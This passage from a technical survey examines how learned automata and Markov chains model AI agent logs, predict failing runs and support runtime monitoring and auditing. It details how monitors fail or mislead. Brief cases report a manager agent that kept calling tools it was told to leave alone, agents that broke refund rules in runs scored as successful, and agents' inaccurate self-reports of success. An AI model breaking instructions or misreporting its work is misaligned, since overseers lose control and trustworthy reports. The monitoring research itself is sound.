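It also misses where the agents most often differ in quality. When two models reached opposite verdicts on the same warning, their investigations were almost as similar as when they agreed. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three configuration files in the same order and looked up the same pattern, but one reported a vulnerability and the other a false alarm. A state machine built from the order of their steps would show the same path up to the verdict and would not explain why they disagreed.

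## Do the learned states show hidden memory or only the last action?

The states of a directly-follows automaton show only the last action. The support agent's automaton has a single state for all errors, so if the log contains the run e e h, a handover after two errors, the automaton also accepts e h and e e e h, handovers after one and three errors. It therefore loses the rule that an auditor would want to check, that the agent hands over after exactly two errors.

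A larger log does not restore the lost distinction between first and second errors. With the probabilities used earlier, a third of all errors are second errors, so the automaton gives every error a one-in-three chance of leading to a handover. In new runs generated from the automaton, 25% end with a human, which matches the true rate, but 28% break the rule of handing over at the second error. Half of the generated runs contain an error. Of those, a third hand over straight after the first error, and another third reach a second error, after which two thirds carry on. The share that breaks the rule is therefore ½ × (⅓ + ⅓ × ⅔), or 28%. The automaton accepts 382 complete runs of up to eight events, but the real agent can produce only 57 of them.

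Alergia can recover this error count from about 100 runs, so state merging can find this kind of memory. It is harder to tell whether real agents' logs contain such memory and whether the learners have found it.

### How much do earlier events add?

Cho and colleagues report that their automata match the next-event predictions of a bigram model, which uses only the last event, to within 0.0009 bits on all twelve datasets. This follows from the construction, since the state is the last event. Two traces with the same events in a different order can therefore reach the same state, as t e t and e t t both end in the state for t. Cho and colleagues claim in their discussion that such traces reach different states, which is wrong in general.

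In one of their experiments, adding the automaton's state to a predictor that already used the last five events reduced its average error from 0.735 to 0.580 bits. The predictor already had the last event, so the state gave it no new information about the past, and the gain must come from better probability estimates. The result therefore doesn't show that the states hold more than the last event.

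To find out whether the past matters, we can measure how uncertain the next event remains when we know more of the events before it. Cho and colleagues estimated this, in bits, for three datasets:

| Previous events known | SWE-agent | SWE-smith | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.16 | 1.98 | 1.69 |
| One | 1.06 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Two | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Three | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The rise in the Mind2Web column shows that the estimates are noisy, because knowing more past events cannot make the next event less predictable on average. On the two coding datasets, knowing the second event back improves prediction, but adding the third makes almost no difference. Cho and colleagues conclude that an agent's next action depends mostly on the one just before it.

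These logs alternate between actions and other events, which suggests a different reading. In the SWE-agent log, the event just before an action is nearly always a message from the harness, which doesn't show what the agent did last. The second event back is the previous action, and the third is another message. So the fall from 1.06 to 0.80 bits comes mostly from knowing one earlier action instead of none. We would expect the flat step after it whether or not older actions matter, because the third event adds only another message. SWE-smith has the same pattern, with tool results making up 47% of its events.

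Longer histories do improve prediction. In a separate measurement on SWE-agent, a predictor given only the last event had an error of 1.071 bits, and one given the last seven had an error of 0.687. An LSTM, a small neural network that updates an internal memory as it reads a sequence, reached 0.507 bits with up to 50 events of context. Cho and colleagues state that the LSTM stays within 0.05 bits of their best seven-event predictor on every shared dataset except one customer-service suite, but their own figures for SWE-agent differ by 0.18 bits. They tested the two predictors on different splits of the data, so the comparison is approximate.

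Their accuracy figures point the same way. The table shows how often each predictor's first guess at the next event was right:

| Dataset | Held-out events | Last event only | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 22,288 | 65.7% | 85.0% |
| tau2-bench telecom | 23,055 | 61.8% | 81.2% |
| tau2-bench airline | 4,020 | 69.2% | 79.6% |
| tau2-bench retail | 10,207 | 72.6% | 80.7% |

The table leaves out SWE-smith, where Cho and colleagues report 100% accuracy from the last event alone. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 0.63 bits of uncertainty they measured there.

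In these logs, then, the last event alone doesn't capture all the history that helps predict the next event. This doesn't show that the agents keep counters, because earlier events can also indicate what kind of task the agent is working on, as in the log that mixed two products. In the tau2-bench suites, they can indicate which of four language models is running. Either makes the history useful for prediction even if the agent remembers nothing.

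Cho and colleagues also tried predicting failure from a longer context. Features based on the last two events did slightly worse than features based on only the last one, lowering the average AUROC by 0.021. This is probably because there are more two-event contexts, so each has fewer visits. In any case, the result is weak evidence against hidden memory. If every run obeys the rule about second errors, the rule cannot help separate successful runs from failed ones, even if it is important to an auditor.

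A longer window also cannot replace a learned state, because the support agent may succeed any number of times between its two errors. A window of $k$ events contains both errors in $1-0.6^{k-1}$ of cases, which is 40% for two events and 95% for seven. A machine with four states covers every case.

### Counting the extra states

Counting the states in a labelled Markov chain is a simple check for memory. Alergia never merges states with different labels, so its chain needs at least one state per symbol, plus a start state. If the chain has more, some symbol has two or more states, which Alergia kept separate because of what came before.

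By this count, Cho and colleagues' Alergia runs produced 10 extra states on SWE-agent, 32 on tau2-bench telecom and 124 on WebArena. They produced none on SWE-smith, Mind2Web and the safety benchmark ATBench, so Alergia returned the same states as the directly-follows automaton on those three.

On SWE-smith, knowing seven events instead of one lowers the prediction error from 0.638 to 0.464 bits, so the history matters, but none of the learned states reflects it. With 400 training traces and a cautious setting of $\alpha$, the differences between individual states were apparently too small for Alergia's test to detect. A chain without extra states is therefore weak evidence that an agent has no memory.

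Extra states may capture the history of the customer, the task or the target machine instead of the agent's. An auditor can check this by comparing the runs that lead to two states with the same label. If the runs differ in whether an earlier error occurred, the states may represent an error count. If they differ by product, the states reflect a mixture of products in the logs.

### A test for memory beyond one step

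TraceToChain, the system that *Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes, tests whether the present state is enough before anyone relies on its chain. It fits a first-order chain, which uses only the present state, and a second-order chain, which also uses the state before. It then computes

$$\Delta_{\text{AIC}} = 2(k_2-k_1) - 2(\ell_2-\ell_1),$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the log-likelihoods of the two chains and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are their numbers of free probabilities. If the result is negative, the extra memory improves the fit by more than its cost, and TraceToChain rejects the first-order chain.

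It also uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare how many steps successful runs took with how many the chain predicts. The test rejects the chain if the two cumulative distributions are too far apart at any point.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tried both tests on simulated logs. On 30 logs from a first-order chain, neither test rejected the first-order model. On 15 logs from a second-order chain, the AIC test rejected it every time, with values of $\Delta_{\text{AIC}}$ between −1,540 and −1,310, but the completion-time test never did.

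The support agent shows how a first-order chain can predict completion times well and still be rejected by AIC. In a typical log of 100 runs, a second-order chain has six more free probabilities than a first-order one and raises the log-likelihood by about 19. So $\Delta_{\text{AIC}}$ is about 12 − 38 = −26, which clearly rejects the first-order chain. But if we treat d as success, the first-order chain's predicted distribution of completion times never differs from the true one by more than about five percentage points. The completion-time test would need roughly 1,100 runs to detect the difference.

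*Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves real benchmark traces to later work, but the uncertainty estimates for SWE-agent suggest that the AIC test would reject the first-order model. Knowing the second event back reduces uncertainty about the next event by 0.26 bits. Over the log's roughly 111,000 events, this gain outweighs even the AIC penalty for the 12,696 extra probabilities in a full second-order chain with 24 symbols.

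The test would reject largely because of the alternating messages, however little the agent remembers. An operator should therefore drop the events that the harness's loop always produces before running the test. Otherwise, a rejection may mean only that the last message didn't show what the last action was. The messages can also hide real memory. If the support agent's log had a message after every call, two neighbouring events could never both be errors, so a second-order chain would miss the error count completely.

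### Does the structure come from the harness or the model?

Cho and colleagues found that one automaton perfectly replays the tau2-bench traces of four language models, and they take this as evidence that the harness shapes the order of events more than the model does. But a perfect score is nearly guaranteed, because the automaton was trained on traces from all four models. Suppose one model's runs are all t t d and another's are all e e h. An automaton built from both logs replays both perfectly, even though the two models share no transitions.

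Replaying one model's traces on an automaton built from another's is more informative. Average fitness was then 0.962 on the airline suite, 0.972 on retail and 0.990 on telecom, compared with 0.999 or higher when the automaton replayed new traces from the same model. The held-out airline traces average about 25 events, so a fitness of 0.962 means the automaton cannot reproduce roughly one event per trace. The shortfall is about 0.8 events per trace for retail and 0.6 for telecom.

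The four models therefore share most of the event order, but changing the model has a measurable effect. Replay also ignores how often each transition occurs. The four agents that Dar compared ran in the same harness but still had clearly different habits.

Koohestani and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect different models to share transitions. They assume that the model assigns a nonzero probability to every action the architecture permits. The set of possible traces then depends only on the architecture and the environment, and changing the model changes only how often each trace occurs. This is little help to an auditor with a finite log, because a transition may be missing either because the harness forbids it or because the model takes it only once in 100,000 runs.

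To separate the model's influence from the harness's, an experimenter has to vary both. Running four models in each of four harnesses, with the same tasks and tools, would give 16 logs. The experimenter could then learn an automaton from each log and measure how much worse it predicts logs from a different model in the same harness, and logs from the same model in a different harness. The symbols would have to mean the same thing in every harness, because otherwise the harnesses would look different even where the agents behaved the same way.

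An experiment that needs less compute replaces the model with a program that picks at random from the available actions. If this random agent also hands over after every second error, the harness or the environment enforces the rule; otherwise, the rule came from the model.

A third experiment could locate the memory. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) divides an agent into two functions. The first uses the language model to choose each action from the latest observation and the agent's memory. The second then updates the memory and consists of the code that manages the conversation, along with any external stores.

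The experimenter can keep the model the same and change the memory, for example by deleting the first error from the conversation just before the second one occurs. If the agent carries on after the second error, the model had been counting errors in the conversation. If it still hands over, a counter outside the conversation is probably enforcing the rule. No passive learner can distinguish these two cases, because both produce the same log.

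### Memory that outgrows a finite machine

The support agent counts only to two. Suppose instead that an agent can open any number of subtasks and must close them all before it finishes. A machine with $n$ states cannot represent this rule. Opening 0, 1, 2 and so on up to $n$ subtasks gives $n+1$ different histories, so at least two of them must lead to the same state. If the machine lets the agent finish after closing every subtask in the shorter history, it also lets the agent finish after closing the same number in the longer one, when some subtasks are still open.

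A state-merging learner would still return a machine. If no run in the log has more than three subtasks open at once, then with enough data the learner finds a machine that is correct for up to three open subtasks and has no transition for opening a fourth. With less data, it may merge states that represent different numbers of open subtasks, and the machine then accepts runs in which the agent finishes with subtasks still open.

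A one-counter automaton can represent the rule exactly. It has a finite set of states and a counter that holds a whole number. It can raise or lower the counter by one at each step, and its next move may depend on whether the counter is zero. Guha and colleagues extended state merging to these machines with an algorithm called OPNI, which marks each symbol in the sample according to whether the counter was zero before it and then runs RPNI on the marked strings.

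OPNI needs accepted and rejected strings, plus the counter's value after every prefix of each string. An ordinary log contains neither rejected strings nor counter values. It may be possible to recover the counter values for one class of machines that Guha and colleagues also study, in which the symbol alone determines whether the counter rises or falls. For example, if an agent's log marks where each subtask starts and ends, we can calculate the number of subtasks still open at each step. But we would have to know in advance that this number is the right counter, and the rejected strings would still be missing.

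In the tests, the learner could also query the target machine, including for the value of its counter after a given string. With this access, it learned most symbol-driven machines with up to 60 states and nearly half of those with 100. An earlier method failed on most machines with more than 20 states.

When different kinds of subtasks can nest, a single number isn't enough. Koohestani and colleagues describe a booking agent that pauses its trip planning to check the customer's calendar, then returns to the plan. If subtasks can start their own subtasks without limit, the agent needs a stack, a list from which it always removes the most recent item. Koohestani and colleagues add that even a group of finite-state agents can do more than a finite-state machine can if the agents share unlimited memory.

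A language model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is always limited, so an agent with no other memory is in principle a finite automaton. That automaton need not be small. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' hacking agent had a window of about 128,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, such a window can hold $10^{640{,}000}$ different texts. A machine with 20 states can describe the agent well only if the agent's behaviour depends on very few features of the text in its window.

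Some memory also outlasts a run. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes memory within a task from memory across tasks. The learners discussed here start every trace in the same state, so they cannot represent memory across tasks. Suppose the support agent keeps a note of each customer's errors and hands over at the second error, even if the first occurred a week earlier. In the log, some runs would show a handover after one error and others would not, and the difference would look random in the learned machine. If the log identifies the customer, the operator can join that customer's runs into one trace before learning.

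### Testing a learner on an agent whose controller is known

The most direct test of whether a learner recovers hidden memory is to log an agent whose controller is known and compare the learned machine with that controller. Neither Cho and colleagues nor Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had a known controller.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* includes a partial version of such a test. For each of seven known chains, it generated 400 runs, fitted a chain to half of them and tested it on the other half. The fitted chains predicted the share of runs that would succeed by a given step to within 5.3 percentage points. But the runs came from a simulator rather than a language model, and the known chains were first-order, so there was no hidden memory to find. The scores were also based on when runs succeed, a kind of evidence that did not reveal second-order memory in the simulated logs.

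A full test could use the support agent with a real language model choosing the actions. The experimenter would write the error counter into the harness, fix the alphabet in advance and give the learner only the log. Unlike a simulated chain, a real model changes its probabilities with the wording of each case, so the test would show whether the learner can recover the error count despite many irrelevant differences.

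Two variants of the agent would make the result easier to interpret. In the first, the harness has no counter, and only the instructions require the model to hand over after two errors. If the learner finds the count in the original agent but not in this variant, the raw traces would show whether the model followed the instruction consistently. The second variant has no error limit, so any error count the learner reports there is false.

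The experimenter can also make tools fail on purpose to control how informative the log is. Running the test at several failure rates would show whether, when failures are rare, the error count is as hard to find with a real model as with the idealised agent.

This controller is small enough that the experimenter can list all 57 possible runs of up to eight events, check that the learned machine accepts them, and count how many impossible runs it also accepts. Pairs such as e e h and e h, which differ by one event, should be checked separately because the rule depends on that difference. A second score is the share of runs generated by the learned machine that break the rule, which should be close to zero and is 28% for a directly-follows automaton. Replay fitness would not help here, since the directly-follows automaton would score 1.000.

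## Can a learned automaton predict or catch failing runs?

An operator can use a learned automaton to score finished runs by how unusual their transitions are, or to monitor a run in progress and step in before it fails. Neither use requires the automaton to match the agent's control structure exactly. An automaton that doesn't track the support agent's error count might still separate good runs from bad ones.

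### Scoring a finished run by its surprise

Suppose a run has the events $a_1,\dots,a_T$, and the automaton is in state $q_t$ just before event $a_t$. The run's surprise is the average number of bits per event:

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 P(a_t\mid q_t).$$

An event with probability ½ adds one bit to the sum, and an event with probability ⅛ adds three.

Scoring runs by their average surprise per event can rank a forbidden run as slightly more normal than a permitted one. In the support agent's directly-follows automaton, an error leads to a success with probability 0.4, to another error with probability 0.133 and to a handover with probability 0.333. The permitted run e e h has transition probabilities of 0.2, 0.133 and 0.333, which give 6.81 bits over three events, or 2.27 per event. The run e e t d breaks the error rule but averages only 2.22 bits per event.

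A machine that tracks the error count does better. Suppose a second error occurs 25 times in its training logs, each time followed by a handover. Cho and colleagues add one to every count so that no event has a probability of zero. With that adjustment, a success after the second error has a probability of 1/29 and adds 4.9 bits, while a handover adds 0.2 bits.

Even a correct automaton measures how rare a run is, and rare runs aren't always failures. If most runs in a log fail, a successful run may be the unusual one. On SWE-agent, where 84% of runs fail, transition surprise alone ranked failing runs above successful ones slightly less often than chance (AUROC 0.452).

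For their main results, Cho and colleagues gave a classifier five summaries of a run's surprise, such as the average and maximum. They added features for each state, including how often the run visited it, how long its messages were and how often they contained errors. On held-out runs from nine datasets, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.703 on SWE-smith to 0.941 on the telecom customer-service suite. It was 0.799 on SWE-agent and 0.894 on the safety benchmark ATBench. Replay fitness alone scored about 0.50, as expected when nearly every run replays perfectly.

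### How much of the signal comes from the automaton?

On SWE-agent, a simpler type of classifier reached 0.813 with the per-state features and 0.793 with features of the event sequence alone, such as its length and how often each pair of events occurred. The gap was also about 0.02 in cross-validation, less than the variation between test folds.

The per-state features included message lengths and error rates, while the sequence features contained no message content. This difference may explain part of the per-state features' small advantage. On SWE-smith, the three most heavily weighted per-state features were two message lengths and an error rate. On SWE-agent, the top five included the length of edit messages and the rate of edit errors.

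Grouping this content by state can be useful, because long edit messages may mean something different from long search messages. But each state of a directly-follows automaton is the last event, so grouping by state is the same as grouping by event type, which doesn't require an automaton. A fair test of the automaton would give the sequence classifier the same lengths and error rates, grouped by event type.

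Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for using surprise. They estimate one set of transition probabilities from successful runs and another from failed ones, and show that comparing a run's surprise under the two is asymptotically the best possible test. The proof assumes that the next event depends only on the current state, which describes these logs poorly. On SWE-agent, a comparison of this kind scored 0.626, below the 0.659 from run length alone.

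They then applied the same features and classifier to Alergia's machines. The table shows the cross-validated AUROC for six datasets.

| Dataset | States, directly-follows | States, Alergia | AUROC, directly-follows | AUROC, Alergia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 10 | 10 | 0.685 | 0.653 |
| tau2-bench airline | 18 | 23 | 0.792 | 0.664 |
| SWE-agent | 25 | 35 | 0.790 | 0.709 |
| AgentNet | 25 | 45 | 0.871 | 0.871 |
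| tau2-bench telecom | 43 | 75 | 0.923 | 0.748 |
| WebArena | 25 | 149 | 0.864 | 0.844 |

Alergia did worse on eight of the nine datasets. Cho and colleagues attribute this to its extra states, which leave fewer observations for each, but the table doesn't fit that explanation well. On WebArena, Alergia has six times as many states as the other algorithm and scores only 0.02 lower, while on the airline suite it has five extra states and scores 0.13 lower. Its WebArena machine also has fewer training events per state than its airline machine, roughly 460 against 700. On SWE-smith, the two algorithms' machines have the same number of states but still score differently, so something else in the comparison probably varied.

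### Failing runs or hard tasks?

A classifier can get a high AUROC by recognising which tasks are hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second only once. If we give every run of the first task a risk of 0.1 and every run of the second a risk of 0.9, the AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.90. But these risks depend only on the task, so they can't be used to predict which attempts at a given task will fail.

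The usual AUROC compares each failing run with every successful run, but in the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, fewer than 0.07% of these pairs came from the same model attempting the same task. On about 80,000 SWE-agent runs, a score based only on how often the model's other attempts at the task failed reached an AUROC of 0.945.

They also rebuilt Cho and colleagues' classifier and obtained 0.806 on complete SWE-agent runs, close to the published 0.799. After one turn, it scored 0.565 over all pairs but only 0.507 on pairs from the same task and model. Their own classifier used features of the messages and tool calls. On pairs from the same task and model, its score rose from 0.517 after two turns to 0.653 after twenty. The twenty-turn score covers only runs that lasted that long, but scores also rose when they followed a fixed group of runs through the first ten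 turns. Runs therefore contain some evidence of their outcome, though little of it appears early.

The same problem probably affects the customer-service scores. Each suite contains the same tasks run by four models, and Cho and colleagues shuffled individual runs into training and test sets. The same task could therefore appear in both sets, and the classifier could partly identify it from the tools the agent called. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues divided tau2-bench by domain, model and agent configuration, and found that predicting a run's failure using only the failure rate of other attempts at the same task gave a median AUROC of 0.855.

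Knowing which tasks are hard is still useful for deciding where to spend computing time, but it gives no reason to stop one attempt at a task and let another continue.

### Watching a run as it unfolds

The runtime monitor that Cho and colleagues tested replays each event through the automaton and raises an alarm based on how much the run repeats itself and how few distinct states it has visited. It doesn't use the classifier. Replay is fast enough for runtime monitoring, taking about 0.006 milliseconds per run on SWE-agent.

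On SWE-agent, the monitor had an F1 score of 0.904, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. On average, it raised the alarm 32% of the way through the run. Flagging every run at the start would score higher, at 0.914, because 84.3% of the runs fail. Lift, the share of correct alarms divided by the overall failure rate, is a better measure here. A lift of 1 means the alarms are correct no more often than they would be on randomly chosen runs.

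| Dataset | Runs that fail | Alarms that are correct | Failures caught | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 84% | 86% | 96% | 1.02 |
| tau2-bench airline | 60% | 76% | 79% | 1.27 |
| tau2-bench retail | 33% | 31% | 60% | 0.95 |
| SWE-smith | 16% | 16% | 100% | 1.00 |

SWE-agent's test set has 400 runs, of which about 63 succeed. The monitor flags about 53 of these, so an operator who stopped every flagged run would lose 84% of the successes. On the airline suite, the monitor does help distinguish failing runs from successful ones, but it still flags about 37% of successful runs, and its alarms come 56% of the way through a run on average.

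A stricter setting raised no false alarms on SWE-agent and caught 11.3% of the failures (about 38 runs). Its alarms came 59% of the way through a run. This setting is more plausible for stopping runs automatically, but it was tested on only 63 successful runs, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 5%.

Repetition is also a sign of only some failures. Cho and colleagues found two groups among SWE-agent's failed runs. In one group, 44% of the failures, the agent got stuck in a loop of edits. In the other, it usually submitted incorrect work after a short run. On WebArena, successful runs looped more than failed ones, so an operator can't assume that a rule about loops will work for another agent.

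Tests of early warning can also leak the outcome if they set the checkpoint at a fraction of the run. Its position then depends on the run's final length, which predicts failure and which a live monitor cannot know. Cho and colleagues use such a checkpoint when they report an AUROC of 0.726 for SWE-agent halfway through a run, against 0.773 at the end. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' reconstruction scored 0.630 with a checkpoint at 25% of the run, but 0.566 with a fixed number of turns that revealed about as much of the run.

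They then replayed recorded runs on 250 coding tasks under a fixed token budget. Choosing tasks by estimated difficulty solved far more tasks than stopping runs early. Adding an automaton-based monitor to this method lowered the average number solved by 0.6 to 4.2, a difference that chance could explain. Stopping runs early helped only when a simulated monitor's AUROC within the same task reached 0.84 with the larger budget and 0.93 with the smaller. Early in a run, the real monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

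Monitors that don't use automata have the same difficulty with early signals. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts failure from a model's internal activations after the first round of interaction. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried such predictors on two coding models, the average within-task AUROC was about 0.51 for each. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) fixes in advance the share of successful runs its monitor may stop, then catches as many failures as it can. *StopLoss* (2026) counts both lost successes and the monitor's own running costs. Either way of reporting would have revealed the weakness that can't be seen from SWE-agent's high F1.

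### Merging states by their risk of failure

Alergia compares how often different events follow two states. If the log records outcomes, a learner can instead compare how often runs fail after each state. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Alergia's formula. Its learner merges two states if a similar share of runs fail within a chosen number of steps after each, and if the same holds for their successors.

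Such a test can make hidden memory easier to find. Suppose the operator counts every handover by the support agent as a failure. The agent's next event has the same probabilities in *no error* and *one error*, but the chance of eventual failure is 25% in the first state and 50% in the second. Comparing these risks can therefore separate the two states without examining events further down the tree. But this method may also merge states that have different rules if their risks are the same.

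Huang and colleagues first train a neural network to predict failure, and it learns an alphabet of 16 or 32 symbols in the process. The network caught between 56% and 93% of failures on four benchmarks, with an alarm threshold meant to flag 10% of successful runs. The automata learned from its symbols averaged between 5 and 32 states. They retained 91% of the network's score on AUPRC, which summarises the trade-off between the share of alarms that are correct and the share of failures caught. That percentage somewhat overstates how well the automata did, because even random guessing has an AUPRC above zero. Huang and colleagues have not yet measured performance on unseen tasks or agents.

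The small automata also group together runs with different risks of failure. In one customer-service automaton, runs in one state had a 14% risk of failing within three steps. Huang and colleagues added a handwritten rule that the agent must read data between any two changes to it. In that state, the risk was 10% for runs that had followed the rule and could make another change without breaking it, and 31% for runs that had already broken it.

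They also checked retail runs against five rules, such as sending refunds only to permitted accounts, and found violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark counts as successful. They confirmed each violation in the original trace, because the automaton can join transitions from different runs into a path that no agent took. A monitor trained only to predict the benchmark's verdict isn't trained to flag these 21 runs.

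### Estimating the chance of an unsafe state

In *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), an expert defines what is unsafe before learning begins. For a household robot, the expert might write three yes-or-no conditions: the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, and the robot has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state, and the unsafe state is the one where the stove is on and the robot has been away too long. ProbGuard learns a Markov chain over these states from recorded runs. During a new run, it calculates the probability of never reaching the unsafe state and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

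In tests with a simulated household agent, 40.6% of unmonitored runs were unsafe and 59.4% completed the task. The strictest monitor stopped a run whenever the probability of staying safe fell below 0.9. With this monitor, 2.6% of runs were unsafe, but only 10.4% completed the task. When the monitor warned the agent at the same threshold instead of stopping it, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and 47.7% completed the task. Warning the agent is a much better tradeoff if that rate of unsafe runs is tolerable.

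ProbGuard also monitored driving software that does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it gave no false alarms on the safe test runs and warned up to 15.8 seconds before a violation, although one warning came only 0.01 seconds before. At 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.7 seconds before a violation, but the monitor also flagged every safe scenario.

Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs, fewer than their theory requires for a guarantee. For the household agent, the requirement is between 530 and 100,000 runs. They also warn that the chain's risk estimates will be wrong if its states omit relevant history. For the support agent, the true chance of an eventual handover after an error and then a success is 50%, but a chain whose state is only the last event gives an estimate of 25%.

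Cho and colleagues compared ProbGuard with their own classifier on five datasets. ProbGuard's average AUROC was 0.641, and their classifier's was 0.817. Because these logs have no expert-defined conditions, they used the last event as ProbGuard's state, and they chose the "unsafe" events by how strongly each was associated with failure. They suggest that ProbGuard scored lower because its states had too few visits, but their own automaton has the same states, apart from its start state. The difference more likely comes from the classifier's extra features, including message content. The comparison shows that this reduced version of ProbGuard predicts task failure poorly, but it is little evidence of how ProbGuard performs when an expert has defined what is unsafe.

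### Learning only from runs that passed

Sharma and colleagues avoid the problem of task difficulty by building a separate model for each task. Their method finds the essential states in 2 to 10 passing runs, and a new run passes if it visits those states in order and ends in the right one. Extra steps are allowed, so an occasional loading screen does not cause a false alarm.

One test of the method involved an agent that opens the code editor VS Code and uses an extension. With a model learned from three passing runs, the method correctly classified all 25 remaining runs, of which 11 had passed and 14 had failed. The agent's own reports of success or failure were 82.2% accurate. A simple share of 25 runs would be a multiple of 4%, so the two accuracies may not cover the same runs.

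A perfect score on 25 runs is compatible with an error rate of up to 11%. The test was also fairly easy, because the product bug was a missing extension in a single synthetic scenario. When Sharma and colleagues used the method to determine whether the agent or the product was at fault, it correctly identified 8 of the 11 product bugs but only 1 of the 3 agent errors.

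## What can an auditor conclude from a learned automaton?

An auditor might want to report that the support agent handed over a particular case, that it usually finishes cases itself, that it never issues a refund before looking up the order, that it always hands over at the second error, or that an update changed its behaviour. Each of these five claims needs different evidence, even though one diagram can seem to support them all.

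### "This happened"

A path through a learned automaton doesn't prove that any run took it. Cho and colleagues illustrate their merge with a trace of five events: user, search, edit, search, execute. Merging the two searches produces a machine that also accepts user, search, execute, in which the agent runs code without editing anything. Each transition on this path occurred in the log, but no run followed the whole path. An auditor who relied on the diagram would wrongly report that the agent had skipped the edit.

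Under-merging causes the opposite mistake. The diagram lacks paths the agent could take, so an auditor may conclude that the agent never does something it often does.

The operator can guard against invented paths by storing the identifiers of the runs that took each transition. The auditor then looks for a run that took every transition on the suspicious path and reads its raw trace. The auditor has to read the trace because a run can take all of these transitions in a different order, as the five-event trace does.

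The raw trace shows what the agent did but may not show why. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues noticed that their hacking agent often ran a command to confirm its administrator rights when it already had enough information to take control. The learned chain shows how often the agent delays like this, but the researchers say they don't know why.

### "This is usual"

A learned automaton best supports claims about common behaviour, because the log contains many examples of it. In the clearest published case, analysing an agent's log exposed a fault that the developers could fix. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, studied a small calculator application at IBM Research. Its three agents all use the language model Llama 3.3 70B. A decomposer breaks an expression into steps, a calculator carries out the steps with arithmetic tools, and a manager delegates the work.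 The manager was instructed to leave the tools to the other agents.

Fournier and colleagues ran the application 290 times on the same formula, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5, which uses each basic operation once. They extracted every tool call with its timestamp and used the agent's name plus the tool's name as the event symbol. They analyzed these events with process mining instead of state merging. One program mapped which calls followed which and how often, and another used the timing of the calls to infer which ones depended on others.

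The maps showed that the manager called the arithmetic tools itself in most runs. They also showed that, less often, the calculator called the tool for evaluating parentheses even though the formula has none. The cause was visible in the logs, where the language model had added parentheses around parts of the expression.

Fournier and colleagues first tried to correct the manager by giving it an empty list of tools, but the manager still called tools. They then reworded the task and the manager's instructions to forbid tool use more strictly. In the runs after this change, only the calculator called the tools.

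This is good evidence that mining a log can help a developer. The instructions set a clear standard, the breach was visible in the raw events, and the new runs tested the correction. But the fault was also easy to find. If the manager breaks the rule in half of all runs, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five runs includes a breach. A table of how often each agent called each tool would have exposed the fault without a mined model. The choice of symbols mattered more than the choice of method, because symbols that recorded only the tool would have hidden the fault from every method. A directly-follows automaton built from the same symbols as the maps would also have shown it.

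Fournier and colleagues also asked how many runs they needed to estimate the frequency of a branch. For a branch taken in a share $p$ of the runs that reach a fork, they use

$$n = \frac{Z^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2},$$

where $E$ is the margin of error and $Z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. At one fork, either the calculator or the manager does the addition after the calculator has done the division. In all, 122 runs reached this fork, and the published figures imply that they split 14 to 108. The margin of error was therefore 5.66 percentage points, and a margin of five would have needed 157 runs.

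The formula fails for a branch that no run has taken, because $p=0$ gives a margin of error of zero. Fournier and colleagues therefore also require more than 298 runs to reach the fork, which gives a 95% chance of observing a branch that 1% of runs take. They calculated that this would have required 418 more runs of the application and decided that such a simple example did not justify the extra work.

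Fournier and colleagues also asked a language model whether the application's specification explained the fork. The model classified the fork as intended, based on the instruction to divide before adding. They note that this instruction doesn't specify which agent should do the addition, the point at issue. An auditor who relied on the model's answer could have excused the fault.

An auditor who claims that a behavior is usual should report the number of runs behind each percentage, not the number of events, because one run stuck in a loop can produce hundreds of failed calls. The auditor should also state the conditions the claim covers. The 290 runs show how three agents handled one formula, and a formula that actually contains parentheses might lead to a different division of work.

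### "This never happens"

An auditor can't tell from the log alone whether a missing event is forbidden or only rare, but can estimate an upper limit on how often it occurs. If the event appears in none of $n$ independent runs, the auditor can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about $3/n$ of runs. For 500 runs, the limit is about 0.6%.

The table shows how many runs an operator needs for a 95% chance of recording a rare action.

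| Share of runs with the action | Runs needed to record it once | Runs needed to record it twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

The last column matters because Cho and colleagues' method deletes most transitions that occur only once. Two occurrences of an action may not be enough to keep it, since both must follow the same event. If an action that occurs in 1 of 10,000 runs is equally likely to follow either of two events, the operator needs about 57,000 runs for a 95% chance that one of the two transitions appears at least twice.

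Cho and colleagues trained their SWE-agent automaton on 1,600 traces. An action that occurs in 1 of 10,000 runs would have a 15% chance of appearing in those traces and only about a 1% chance of appearing twice. Their filter deletes transitions but keeps every state, so an action recorded once may leave a state that no path reaches. An auditor should look for such states and read the runs that produced them.

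These figures assume independent runs. Cho and colleagues found that dependence between traces raised the number their method needed by about 11% on average.

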